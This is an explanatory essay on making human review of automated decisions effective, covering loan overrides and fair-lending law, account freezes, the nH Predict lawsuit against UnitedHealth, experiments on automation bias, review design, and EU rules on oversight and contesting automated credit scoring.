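Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found a similar pattern at a Chinese small-business lender. Loan officers added more profit to the AI's recommendations when they used soft information, such as impressions of a business that don't fit on a form, and less when their own interests diverged from the lender's. *Rise of the Machines* also found a larger gap between people and the algorithm where conflicts of interest were likely. A lender that pays officers bonuses for the number of loans approved should therefore be suspicious when they approve applicants the AI would reject.

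Encouraging loan officers to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically, rather than accept them automatically, may also help. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to do this.

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) studied how customers respond when a person has the final say. Their experiment concerned investment advice, not lending decisions. At a large German savings bank, 27 bankers each assessed ten real personal loans as possible investments, before and after seeing an AI model's risk ratings. The bankers' final recommendations differed from the model's in 30 percent of cases but were about as accurate.

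The researchers then gave 130 customers 100 euros to invest or keep for each of ten loans. One group got advice from the AI alone, another got it from a banker working with the AI, and a third got the banker's advice without hearing about the AI. For the four loans on which the banker and the AI agreed, 79.2 percent of decisions matched the advice when it came from both together, and 68.3 percent did when it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, the gap was 15.5 percentage points after adjusting for other differences. Customers followed the banker about as often when nobody mentioned the AI.

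An online experiment suggested that the main reason was emotional trust in the human adviser, rather than a belief that the advice was more accurate. This trust benefited the bank's customers because seven of the ten recommendations were right, but it would have cost them money if the advice had been poor. A bank therefore shouldn't treat customers' acceptance of a decision as evidence that the employee who signed it improved it.

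### Comparing overrides between groups

Discretion can discriminate even if the score doesn't. To find out, a lender should compare how often applicants from different groups get an override when their scores are similar. A comparison of overall rates can mislead, as in this invented example of low-side overrides:

| Predicted default risk | Group A: approved | Group B: approved |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 20% | 60 of 300 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
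| Over 20% | 4 of 100 (4%) | 12 of 300 (4%) |
| All below the cut-off | 64 of 400 (16%) | 22 of 400 (5.5%) |

Overall, group A gets overrides almost three times as often as group B, mostly because more of group A's applicants are close to the cut-off. If officers had treated group B as they treated group A at each level of risk, they would have approved 32 of its members, or 8 percent. The remaining difference is ten people, all in the 15 to 20 percent band. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in this band only about 2 times in 100.

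The lender should then read the files in that band. Group B's applicants may have had less evidence of extra income, or officers may have asked group A's applicants for payslips and refused group B's without asking. Reason codes wouldn't reveal the second problem, because applicants who were never asked have no code. The lender should make the same comparison for high-side overrides and for discounts on the interest rate.

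American lenders often don't know the race of applicants for loans other than mortgages, so analysts estimate it from names and addresses. These estimates are wrong for many individuals and can hide a real difference between groups.

### The Earnest settlement

A Massachusetts settlement shows what can go wrong when nobody monitors overrides. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and change its practices (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

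The agreement that ended the Massachusetts Attorney General's investigation, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, gives the details. Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception to its models' recommendations. The state alleged that, in practice, individual underwriters could override both approvals and prices until 2018. Earnest had no written policy on how to decide exceptions and no set way of recording them. A five-page appendix listed factors to consider but did not explain how to weigh them. Underwriters could offer a discount to someone who worked at a top law firm even if the score called for a higher rate. Some applicants with similar finances got different results, and staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages.

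The reason codes were also unreliable. When staff refused someone for a reason that wasn't in the drop-down menu, they picked a different reason from the list, so some applicants received a false explanation.

The state also alleged that Earnest designed a later model at least partly to reproduce its earlier lending decisions. Such a model repeats old habits, like insurers' software that learns from past claims decisions. Training on whether borrowers repaid is safer, although those data still leave out applicants whom underwriters refused.

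The settlement still allows manual exceptions. Earnest has to train its underwriters in fair-lending law, review their decisions every year, keep records for at least four years, and have controls to prevent discriminatory overrides of scores or prices. The settlement sets no maximum override rate and doesn't specify who must approve an exception.

Some of the alleged unfairness came from Earnest's software. Until September 2017, one model used the average default rate at the college an applicant had attended, which the state alleged penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants. Until June 2023, another rule automatically rejected anyone who was neither a citizen nor a green card holder, before any assessment of whether they could repay. Overriding individual refusals would be a poor remedy for either rule, and the settlement bars Earnest from using both.

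### American law on disparate impact in late 2026

The complaint about college default rates alleged disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. Such a claim doesn't require proof that the lender intended to discriminate. Regulation B, the federal rules for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), recognised these claims from 1977 under the name "effects test", according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by NCLC, a consumer group that opposes the recent changes.

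On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, removed the effects test, with the change taking effect on July 21. Its summary, *12 CFR Part 1002*, states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability. *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (Venable, 2026) reports that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead. The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

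Two lawsuits challenge the new rule. Fair-housing groups, community groups and two companies filed the first in Washington, D.C., in May. They argue that the statute itself permits disparate-impact claims, so the bureau had no authority to abolish them. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), they didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments are scheduled to continue until January 12, 2027. The blog predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court, which may well side with the bureau because ECOA lacks the wording that usually supports such claims. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in Boston on October 29.

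The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under it in 2015. In January 2026 the federal housing department proposed withdrawing its regulation on such claims, but Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) points out that liability would survive under the court precedents. State law can also apply. Massachusetts brought its claims against Earnest under its own consumer protection act, although the one about college default rates relied partly on ECOA.

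Lenders still have good reason to compare overrides between groups. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and a lender may be committing it if it refuses Black applicants the exceptions it gives white applicants with the same score and evidence. The federal regulator may now be less likely to act on a statistical gap alone, but a lender that finds one can read the files and correct the decisions.

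The new rule also limits special purpose credit programmes, which ECOA allows for people who might otherwise be unable to get credit. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. A hardship fund based on an applicant's circumstances, such as fleeing violence, doesn't need these criteria.

### Frozen accounts and customers in hardship

When a bank freezes an account, a correct decision that comes late can do as much harm as a wrong one. A customer who can't reach her wages for a fortnight may miss her rent, even if the bank later apologises.

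The threshold formula can show how long a freeze makes sense. Suppose a bank's software gives a 2,000 payment a 5 percent chance of being fraudulent, and each day of the freeze costs an innocent customer 50. Freezing the account prevents an expected loss of 100 (5 percent of 2,000). After two days, the expected harm from the freeze is 95 (a 95 percent chance that an innocent customer has lost 100), and after three days it is about 143. The bank should therefore find better evidence within two days or release the money. Holding only the suspicious payment does less harm if the customer can still use the rest of her balance.

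An employee may be unable to release the money because sanctions or a court order require the bank to hold it. Laws against money laundering also often forbid staff to tell a customer that they have reported a suspicion. When the law allows it, a customer who reports urgent need should reach someone who can release at least enough for rent, food and medicine the same day. Closing an account calls for more caution than a short hold, because the customer may struggle to open another. Unless the law prevents it, the bank should give her notice and let her move her money first.

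American regulators have punished banks for automated freezes. In 2022 they fined Bank of America a total of $225 million over its handling of unemployment benefits during the pandemic, when a faulty fraud filter froze people's accounts. That year the CFPB also found that a faulty filter at Wells Fargo had frozen more than a million accounts, locking customers out of their money for at least two weeks on average. For disputed electronic payments, US rules generally give a bank ten business days to investigate. If it needs longer, it usually has to credit the money provisionally. These rules don't cover every freeze, but the same approach would help with others, because customers wouldn't have to go without their money during a slow investigation.

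Customers who fall behind on a loan also need a quick decision. Britain's financial regulator requires consumer lenders to treat people in arrears with forbearance, for example by temporarily accepting lower payments or suspending interest. The EU's revised consumer credit directive, which applies from November 2026, requires lenders to show reasonable forbearance, where appropriate, before they start enforcement proceedings.

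Forbearance can be in the lender's interest. Suppose a borrower loses his job, and the software is about to send his account to debt collectors. A three-month pause would cost the lender 150 and lower the risk of default from 40 to 30 percent. If a default would cost the lender 6,000, the pause saves 600 on average, a net gain of 450. The pause would break even if it lowered the risk by 2.5 percentage points. The employee should stop the referral first and check the borrower's documents afterwards, because a few days' delay costs the lender little, while a default on the borrower's credit record can make it harder for him to borrow for years.

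## Making human review effective

Human review of an automated decision works only if the reviewer notices when the decision is wrong and is willing to change it. Laws and company policies often do little more than give reviewers the power to change decisions. Poland's employment advisers and the staff who checked Australia's Robodebt notices formally had this power but rarely used it.

Review can also make results worse. If software is wrong in 50 of every 1,000 cases, and a reviewer catches 30 of those mistakes but also overturns 38 (4 percent) of the 950 correct decisions, the total rises from 50 mistakes to 58. At these rates, the reviewer improves the results only if the software is wrong in more than 6.25 percent of cases. Reviewers therefore have to be more careful about overriding software that is more accurate.

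### Why reviewers don't use their power

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In the experiments on medical advice, both experienced radiologists and doctors trained to evaluate AI showed it. Even diligent reviewers can develop it, because someone who has seen a system get 200 cases right has good reason to expect it to get the next one right, and most checks will turn out to be unnecessary.

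Reviewers who lack time have to trust the software. A reviewer with 120 files in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each. If it takes 15 minutes to read a file properly, the reviewer can check only 32 and has to accept the software's decision on the other 88.

A reviewer may also have doubts and keep quiet about them. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, built a mathematical model of a decision-maker who pays an extra personal price for mistakes made against the software's advice. For a bail judge, this is the extra blame if a defendant released against the software's advice commits a crime. Call it D, and keep the earlier symbols for the moral costs of a false positive and a false negative. After a recommendation to detain, the judge detains if

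p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN + D)

The risk p already includes anything the judge learned from the recommendation, so D adds pressure but no information. With moral costs of 4 and 1, as in the earlier example, the threshold without D is 0.8, and the judge releases a defendant with a 60 percent risk. If D is 3, the threshold falls to 4 / (4 + 1 + 3), or 0.5, and the judge jails him, even though the judge's risk estimate and moral views haven't changed.

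The model also allows for a penalty for needlessly jailing someone whom the software would have released. In practice, this penalty is probably much weaker, because courts rarely find out that a detention was needless.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that software should give a recommendation less often if people are reluctant to overrule it, and should sometimes give none. In their example, a judge and a program each get one random number between 0 and 1, and the defendant will offend if the two numbers add up to at least 1. The table shows the share of wrong decisions for a judge who considers both kinds of error equally bad. In the last column, a release against advice that goes wrong harms the judge three times as much as any other mistake.

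| What the program tells the judge | Wrong decisions, no extra penalty | Wrong decisions, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| "Release" or "detain" | 12.5% | 14.1% |
| "Release", "detain" or, for the middle third of its numbers, no recommendation | 8.3% | 9.0% |

Most of the improvement in the last row comes from the judge learning more from three possible messages than from two. The penalty for defying advice also does less damage, because the judge gets no advice in the middle third. Real cases are more complicated, and withholding a risk score discards information, so withholding it makes sense only where the score is little help in deciding what to do.

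### The nH Predict lawsuit

Employers can deliberately make it riskier for their staff to disagree with an AI. The plaintiffs in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, allege, among other things, that this happened. They had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits.

The case concerns nH Predict, a program that forecasts how patients will recover in a nursing home after a hospital stay. It compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of 6 million patients, according to articles by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT, reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. Its output includes an expected length of stay and a discharge date. UnitedHealth Group says in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’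 Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that the program also estimates how much function patients will regain, their risk of returning to hospital and the help they will need afterwards.

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages this care. Its care coordinators, about 2,000 nurses, physical therapists and other staff, can approve further care but can't refuse it. About 122 medical directors, all physicians, decide whether to refuse it, so on paper a human makes every refusal.

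Relying on STAT's reporting, the plaintiffs allege in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that the company told staff to keep nursing home stays within 1 percent of the forecast length, and that it disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated. STAT's *Denied by AI* describes the 1 percent as an overall target. If so, 100 patients forecast to stay 15 days each would have 15 spare days between them, and one patient who needed a month would use them all.

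STAT also followed individual patients, including Dolores Millam, who broke her leg in 2020. Her doctor ordered her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks, but the algorithm predicted a stay of 15 days. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying a couple of days after the predicted date, when staff were still moving her with a hoist. She stayed for almost three months, at a cost of nearly $40,000, and a judge later decided that the insurer should pay all of it. The ruling doesn't show that the software caused the refusal. In another case, a medical director at a different insurer that used naviHealth cited the forecast of 16.6 days when arguing that the patient no longer qualified for care.

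UnitedHealth Group denies using nH Predict to refuse coverage. It says medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool. It acknowledges that coordinators use the forecasts to help schedule the next review, although the coordinators have the final say over the date. A forecast could therefore affect a refusal even if the medical director didn't rely on it, by influencing when someone first asks whether the patient should leave. Nobody has yet established how often that happens.

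The best-known and weakest claim about the program is the plaintiffs' allegation that it has a 90 percent error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, notes that the figure was still circulating as breaking news in September 2026. It rests on the plaintiffs' belief that more than 90 percent of appealed refusals are reversed. They also say that about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal, a figure from a study of another kind of health insurance. With those numbers, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and about 180 reversals, and nobody would re-examine the other 99,800 refusals. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the other refusals may be much lower. A high reversal rate is still a good reason to review refusals that were not appealed.

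No court has decided whether the main allegations are true. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, since the plan documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In June he limited these claims to breaches of the documents' terms. The company then asked to address first whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. In the *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused to split the process this way.

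In the March 9 *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), Elkins gave the plaintiffs much of what they wanted. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether it was meant to replace physicians, along with reviews by its internal AI board. It must also show how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors, which should help settle whether the 1 percent target existed and what happened to people who missed it. It does not have to disclose the source code, data or rules. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, the company must also identify the staff involved in coverage denials for 300 potential class members.

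Elkins cited a Senate investigation that found the company's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This fits the plaintiffs' account. But naviHealth's staff and the software arrived together, so we can't tell from the timing alone which of them was responsible for the increase. Elkins explicitly left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

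The court later gave the company until April 29 to produce the documents (InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*). In May, its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to request class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, and set the trial for December 2027 at the earliest. These dates may be delayed, because on September 1 the court allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer to the complaint and told both sides to propose new deadlines (*Minute Entry*, 2026).

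### The European Commission's experiment

Reviewers can also fail without pressure from an employer. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment for the European Commission with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which players could repay or keep money that someone had lent them. They then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

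Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times and earned more if a chosen applicant had worked hard or repaid generously. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 saw the fair AI's grades and 477 saw the generic AI's. The researchers told those with an AI whether it took gender and nationality into account, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

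Without AI, participants favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but didn't reduce bias by nationality. With the generic AI, participants discriminated against women and Italians. Human review therefore failed to stop the AI's discrimination even though the reviewers knew about it.

The Commission's two public summaries give different impressions of how much people relied on the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) says they "largely ignored AI advice", while the Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) says they were "just as likely" to follow either AI. Both descriptions fit the results. When the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, barely above chance, and the fair AI's grades had no more influence than the generic AI's.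 Even this weak influence was enough to reverse the direction of gender discrimination.

Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time. Participants with AI advice earned no more than those without it, and their preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices just as much. Gaudeul and colleagues see this as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias.

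In follow-up sessions with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override. Adding numbers for a few euros differs greatly from doing a job or repaying a mortgage, so these effects may differ in size at real banks. But the experiment is good evidence that warning reviewers about bias doesn't enable them to remove it.

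### Advice that gives moral reasons

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people stand firm on moral questions. It gave 165 people in Russia 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered alone. The other three groups heard other answers first, and in 12 of the dilemmas these went against common moral views. One group heard them from six actors posing as fellow participants on a video call. Another heard a supposed AI that gave only its choice, and the last heard one that added a sentence or two of moral reasoning. Both AIs were recordings that a researcher played.

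In the study, AI advice with moral reasons swayed people about as much as social pressure from the actors did. On an index where a lower score means more conformity, people averaged 1.12 after hearing the actors, 1.23 after AI advice with reasons and 1.56 after AI advice without them. With only about 41 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference between the actors and the AI with reasons. It also had no group that heard moral reasons from a human, so the reasons may have mattered more than the belief that they came from an AI.

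Among people who heard the actors, 56 percent of spoken answers differed sharply from what the same person wrote privately on a form, compared with 2.6 percent among those who heard the AI's reasons. The AI seems to have persuaded people, whereas the actors mainly got them to agree in public.

Language models can give reviewers a fluent moral argument for almost any recommendation. A reviewer who reads the argument before forming a view may sincerely adopt it without feeling any pressure. It therefore makes sense to show reviewers the facts and the prediction first, and any moral argument only after they have written down a view.

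### Designing the review

The most useful question to ask a reviewer is probably "What do you know about this case that the software wasn't given?" In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong had people forecast product demand with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to give the algorithm's forecast about the same weight each time, whether or not they had information the algorithm lacked.

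If an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 and a shopkeeper expects 140 because of a festival missing from the algorithm's data, the shopkeeper should forecast 140. If the 140 is only a hunch, 100 is probably better. Averaging the two gives 120, which is too low in the first case and probably too high in the second. Showing people which facts the algorithm used reduced their forecasting errors by 25 percent, and training them to depart from its forecast only when they had information it lacked reduced errors by 34 percent. This is easy to copy, since a screen can list the algorithm's inputs and ask whether the reviewer knows anything relevant that isn't listed. It helps only with predictions, so a reviewer who objects to the threshold for acting on a prediction needs a separate place to record that.

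Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the software's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the interface forced them to think, for example by asking for their decision first, than when it gave ordinary explanations. People liked the most effective designs least. Recording a judgement first is only a partial remedy, because the dermatology doctors who were misled by citations had also done so. But it lets an office count how often reviewers switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the software's, and how often they did the reverse.

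Many offices ask for a written reason only when someone overrides the AI. That makes agreeing easier and adds to D in McLaughlin and Spiess's formula. Asking for a one-sentence reason either way removes the difference. Unlike "I agree with the score", a reason such as "I followed the score because the missed hearing is confirmed and he gave no explanation" shows that someone looked at the case. The argument for this is based more on incentives than on trials, and staff may paste in the same sentence every time.

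Human review doesn't work if reviewers don't have time to read the case file. Managers can protect that time by capping the number of cases per day and leaving speed out of performance reviews. If they can't afford enough reviewers, it is better to review fewer decisions properly, starting with those that could do the most harm, than to have someone glance at all of them.

Planted test cases show whether reviewers notice mistakes. The office inserts some files in which it knows the AI's recommendation is wrong and others in which it is right, and intercepts the decisions before they affect anyone. One reviewer's results give only a rough estimate, since catching 12 of 20 planted errors is consistent with a true detection rate from about 36 to 81 percent. If a team catches 120 of 200, the range narrows to about 53 to 67 percent. The office should tell staff that it runs these tests to improve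 the review, because people who fear punishment may override correct recommendations to be safe.

Audits usually focus on overrides, which gives staff another reason to agree with the software. An office should also take a random sample of agreements and have a second person decide each case without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. If the second reviewer decides 6 out of 100 cases differently, and the office agreed with the software 2,000 times that month, about 120 of those agreements may be wrong, with a plausible range of roughly 45 to 250. The second reviewer can also be mistaken, so someone has to read the disputed files.

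Here is what these measures might cost an office that reviews 2,000 decisions a month:

| Measure | Staff hours a month |
|---|---|
| Reading every file, 12 minutes each | 400 |
| Recording a judgement first, 3 extra minutes each | 100 |
| Writing a reason for every decision, 1 minute each | 33 |
| Second review of 100 agreements, 20 minutes each | 33 |
| Reviewing 40 planted cases, 12 minutes each | 8 |

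The times are guesses, but reading the files will nearly always take the longest. Planted cases and audits of cases where the reviewer agreed with the AI take less time, although someone has to prepare the planted files. An office with little money should start with these two, because the results show whether it needs the other measures.

### Signs that review has failed

The clearest warning sign that human review isn't working is an override rate near zero. If audits suggest that the software is wrong in 5 percent of cases and staff override 0.2 percent, they are catching at most one mistake in 25. But a low rate is fine if the software is almost always right, and every other warning sign could also have an innocent explanation.

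| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Staff almost never override | The software is very accurate | Plant errors and audit agreements |
| Reviews take seconds | The cases are simple | Time a colleague reading the same files properly |
| Overrides fall after a new staff target | A software update fixed mistakes | Compare the dates and ask staff in confidence |
| One reviewer overrides far more than another | They get different cases | Give both the same 20 files |
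| The same reason appears in hundreds of files | Many cases are alike | Read a sample against the evidence |

A low override rate can also hide disagreement. Some of the pretrial workers Riley interviewed changed the inputs until the software gave the answer they wanted, and these cases would be counted as agreement. Logging when staff edit an entry and recalculate the score would make some of this visible.

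### What the EU AI Act will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

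These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used for purposes the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing creditworthiness, choosing job applicants and assisting judges. They will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, including many medical devices.

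Article 14 sets no minimum time per case and doesn't require proof that reviewers catch mistakes. Its provision on automation bias looks weak given the evidence. The doctors in Pakistan had completed a course on evaluating AI output, and the professionals in the Commission's experiment knew that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate. An organisation could train its staff and install a stop button, and still have reviewers who approve everything. Planted cases and audits would better show that the oversight is effective.

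### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, doubts that rules requiring human review can work. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He also argues that the promise of oversight legitimises flawed systems, because an agency can answer any criticism of its software by pointing to the human who has the final say. That person may then be blamed for the software's faults.

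The *Loomis* ruling relied on written warnings and judges' discretion to prevent misuse of the COMPAS score. If judges can't tell when the score is wrong, these safeguards make using the score look more acceptable without making it much safer.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

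Reviewers sometimes catch serious mistakes, as child-welfare workers in Allegheny County seem to have done when risk scores were wrongly low. But those workers had unusually good conditions, so their record doesn't show that review works wherever a policy calls for it.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept much of the criticism. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means. They propose spreading oversight over at least three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct a single report, a developer might watch for declining accuracy across thousands of reports, and a compliance officer might order the model's retraining. This addresses a weakness of case-by-case review, which can't reveal faults like the cost-based health algorithm's. However, it needs more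 staff, and extra layers won't help if the people in each one assume that someone else has done the checking.

Another reply is that ending review leaves either software that nobody checks or people deciding alone, and most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city predicted worse than the score. Green's proposal doesn't require either, because it lets an agency keep human review if it can show that the review works. An agency can begin to test this with planted cases before it adopts the software. If its reviewers catch only 10 of 50 planted errors, it should assume that roughly four in five of the software's mistakes will reach the public, and decide on that basis whether to use it.

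## Giving reasons and hearing an appeal

Even a careful reviewer sees only what is in the file. The person it concerns may know that a debt belongs to someone with the same name, or that the clinic never sent the scan. Contestation, a challenge to a decision by the person it affects, is a way to bring in that knowledge. It requires:

1. notice that software played a part in the decision
2. reasons specific enough to answer
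3. a chance to add facts, or to argue that the rule is unjust
4. a reviewer with the power to change the result
5. a deadline, for the organisation as well as for the person

Suppose a bank refuses to lend a plumber 12,000 euros for a van because a credit bureau's score puts him just below the cut-off. (The plumber is invented.) If the bank doesn't mention the score, he may assume that someone disliked his accounts and waste a week preparing better ones. If it does, he still has to find out what lowered the score. How much he can do depends on the reason he gets:

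| Reason the bank gives | What the plumber can do |
|---|---|
| "You did not meet our criteria" | Almost nothing |
| "Your credit score was too low" | Ask the bureau for his file and guess |
| "Too many recent addresses" | Check his addresses, if he can find out which ones count |
| "Your file lists four addresses since 2023. With two, we would have approved the loan" | Correct the list, or object to counting addresses at all |

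He then needs someone to send his evidence to. An employee who can only run the same score again can't help if he objects to the score itself. He also needs a timely answer, because a correct one after three months is too late if the seller will hold the van for only two weeks.

### Wrong facts and wrong rules

If two of the four addresses belong to another man with the same name, the plumber can argue that the bank has his facts wrong. If he did live at all four, because his landlords kept selling the flats, he may still argue that a rule that marks people down for moving is unfair.

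Most appeal procedures only let people dispute facts. American consumers can dispute an inaccurate entry in a credit file, and the credit bureau generally has 30 days to investigate. An accurate entry stays, even if it is unfair to count it. European data protection law similarly lets people correct wrong data. An employee who handles a complaint may be able to delete a wrong address in a minute but have no authority to change a formula that scores millions of people.

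Bank employees should not be able to waive a rule for anyone who argues well, because people who complain would then get better treatment than people in the same position who don't. But someone should still hear the argument. The bank could log each objection to a rule, send it to whoever sets that rule and answer by a fixed date. Any change should then apply to everyone, including people who never complained.

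An objection to a rule is most likely to succeed when a higher rule contradicts it. The inspector general of the US health department had experts examine 250 prior authorization denials that Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Its report *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* estimates that 13 percent of such denials were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules. One common cause was an error of fact, in which insurers said documents were missing when the patient's records were already sufficient. Another was that insurers applied their own criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. A patient could challenge the X-ray requirement by pointing out that Medicare had no such rule. It is much harder for a patient to challenge Medicare's own rule as unjust, because the insurer's reviewer has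 to apply it.

### The right to human review in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, contains the best-known right to human review. It covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. Organisations may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. These rights are broad enough to include a moral objection, but the organisation doesn't have to agree with it.

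Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, cites guidance from European regulators that human involvement must be more than "a token review". Article 22 therefore still applies when an employee approves every score.

When a bank refused someone a loan because of a credit score, the credit bureau could say that it had only calculated the number and the bank had made the decision, while the bank could say that it didn't know how the bureau had calculated the number. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau. The court held that a score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This lets the applicant demand an explanation from the bureau, which knows the formula.

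### How much a company must explain

A second case showed how little some companies explain. An Austrian woman, called CK in the court papers, wanted a mobile phone contract for 10 euros a month. The operator refused after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recounts that the company told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". She couldn't tell from this whether her age, her address or something else had counted against her.

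An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the woman the company had scored should get much more: her data, the formula, the value the company gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether its explanation was true.

The CJEU's February 2025 ruling requires less than that. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. It doesn't have to disclose its algorithm, which most people couldn't use. The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The court suggested a company could state how far different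 data would have changed the result, as the bank does in the last row of the plumber's table.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides, rather than simply refuse, as CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains. This also addresses the reasonable worry that full disclosure would help competitors copy a model or applicants game it.

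An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company owed CK a better explanation, but the CJEU did not decide in her favour until more than five years later. Few people would pursue a dispute over a 10-euro phone contract for that long.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied these principles to four SCHUFA cases on October 21, 2026. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that SCHUFA won the appeals and that a court in Dresden must hear the cases again. But in its written judgments, the Federal Court rejected SCHUFA's general claim that explaining how it weighs data would reveal a protected algorithm. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that if a score was decisive in whether a bank or shop would do business with someone, SCHUFA must explain its rating of each kind of data and the weight each rating carried. The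 judges also named six regional courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers.

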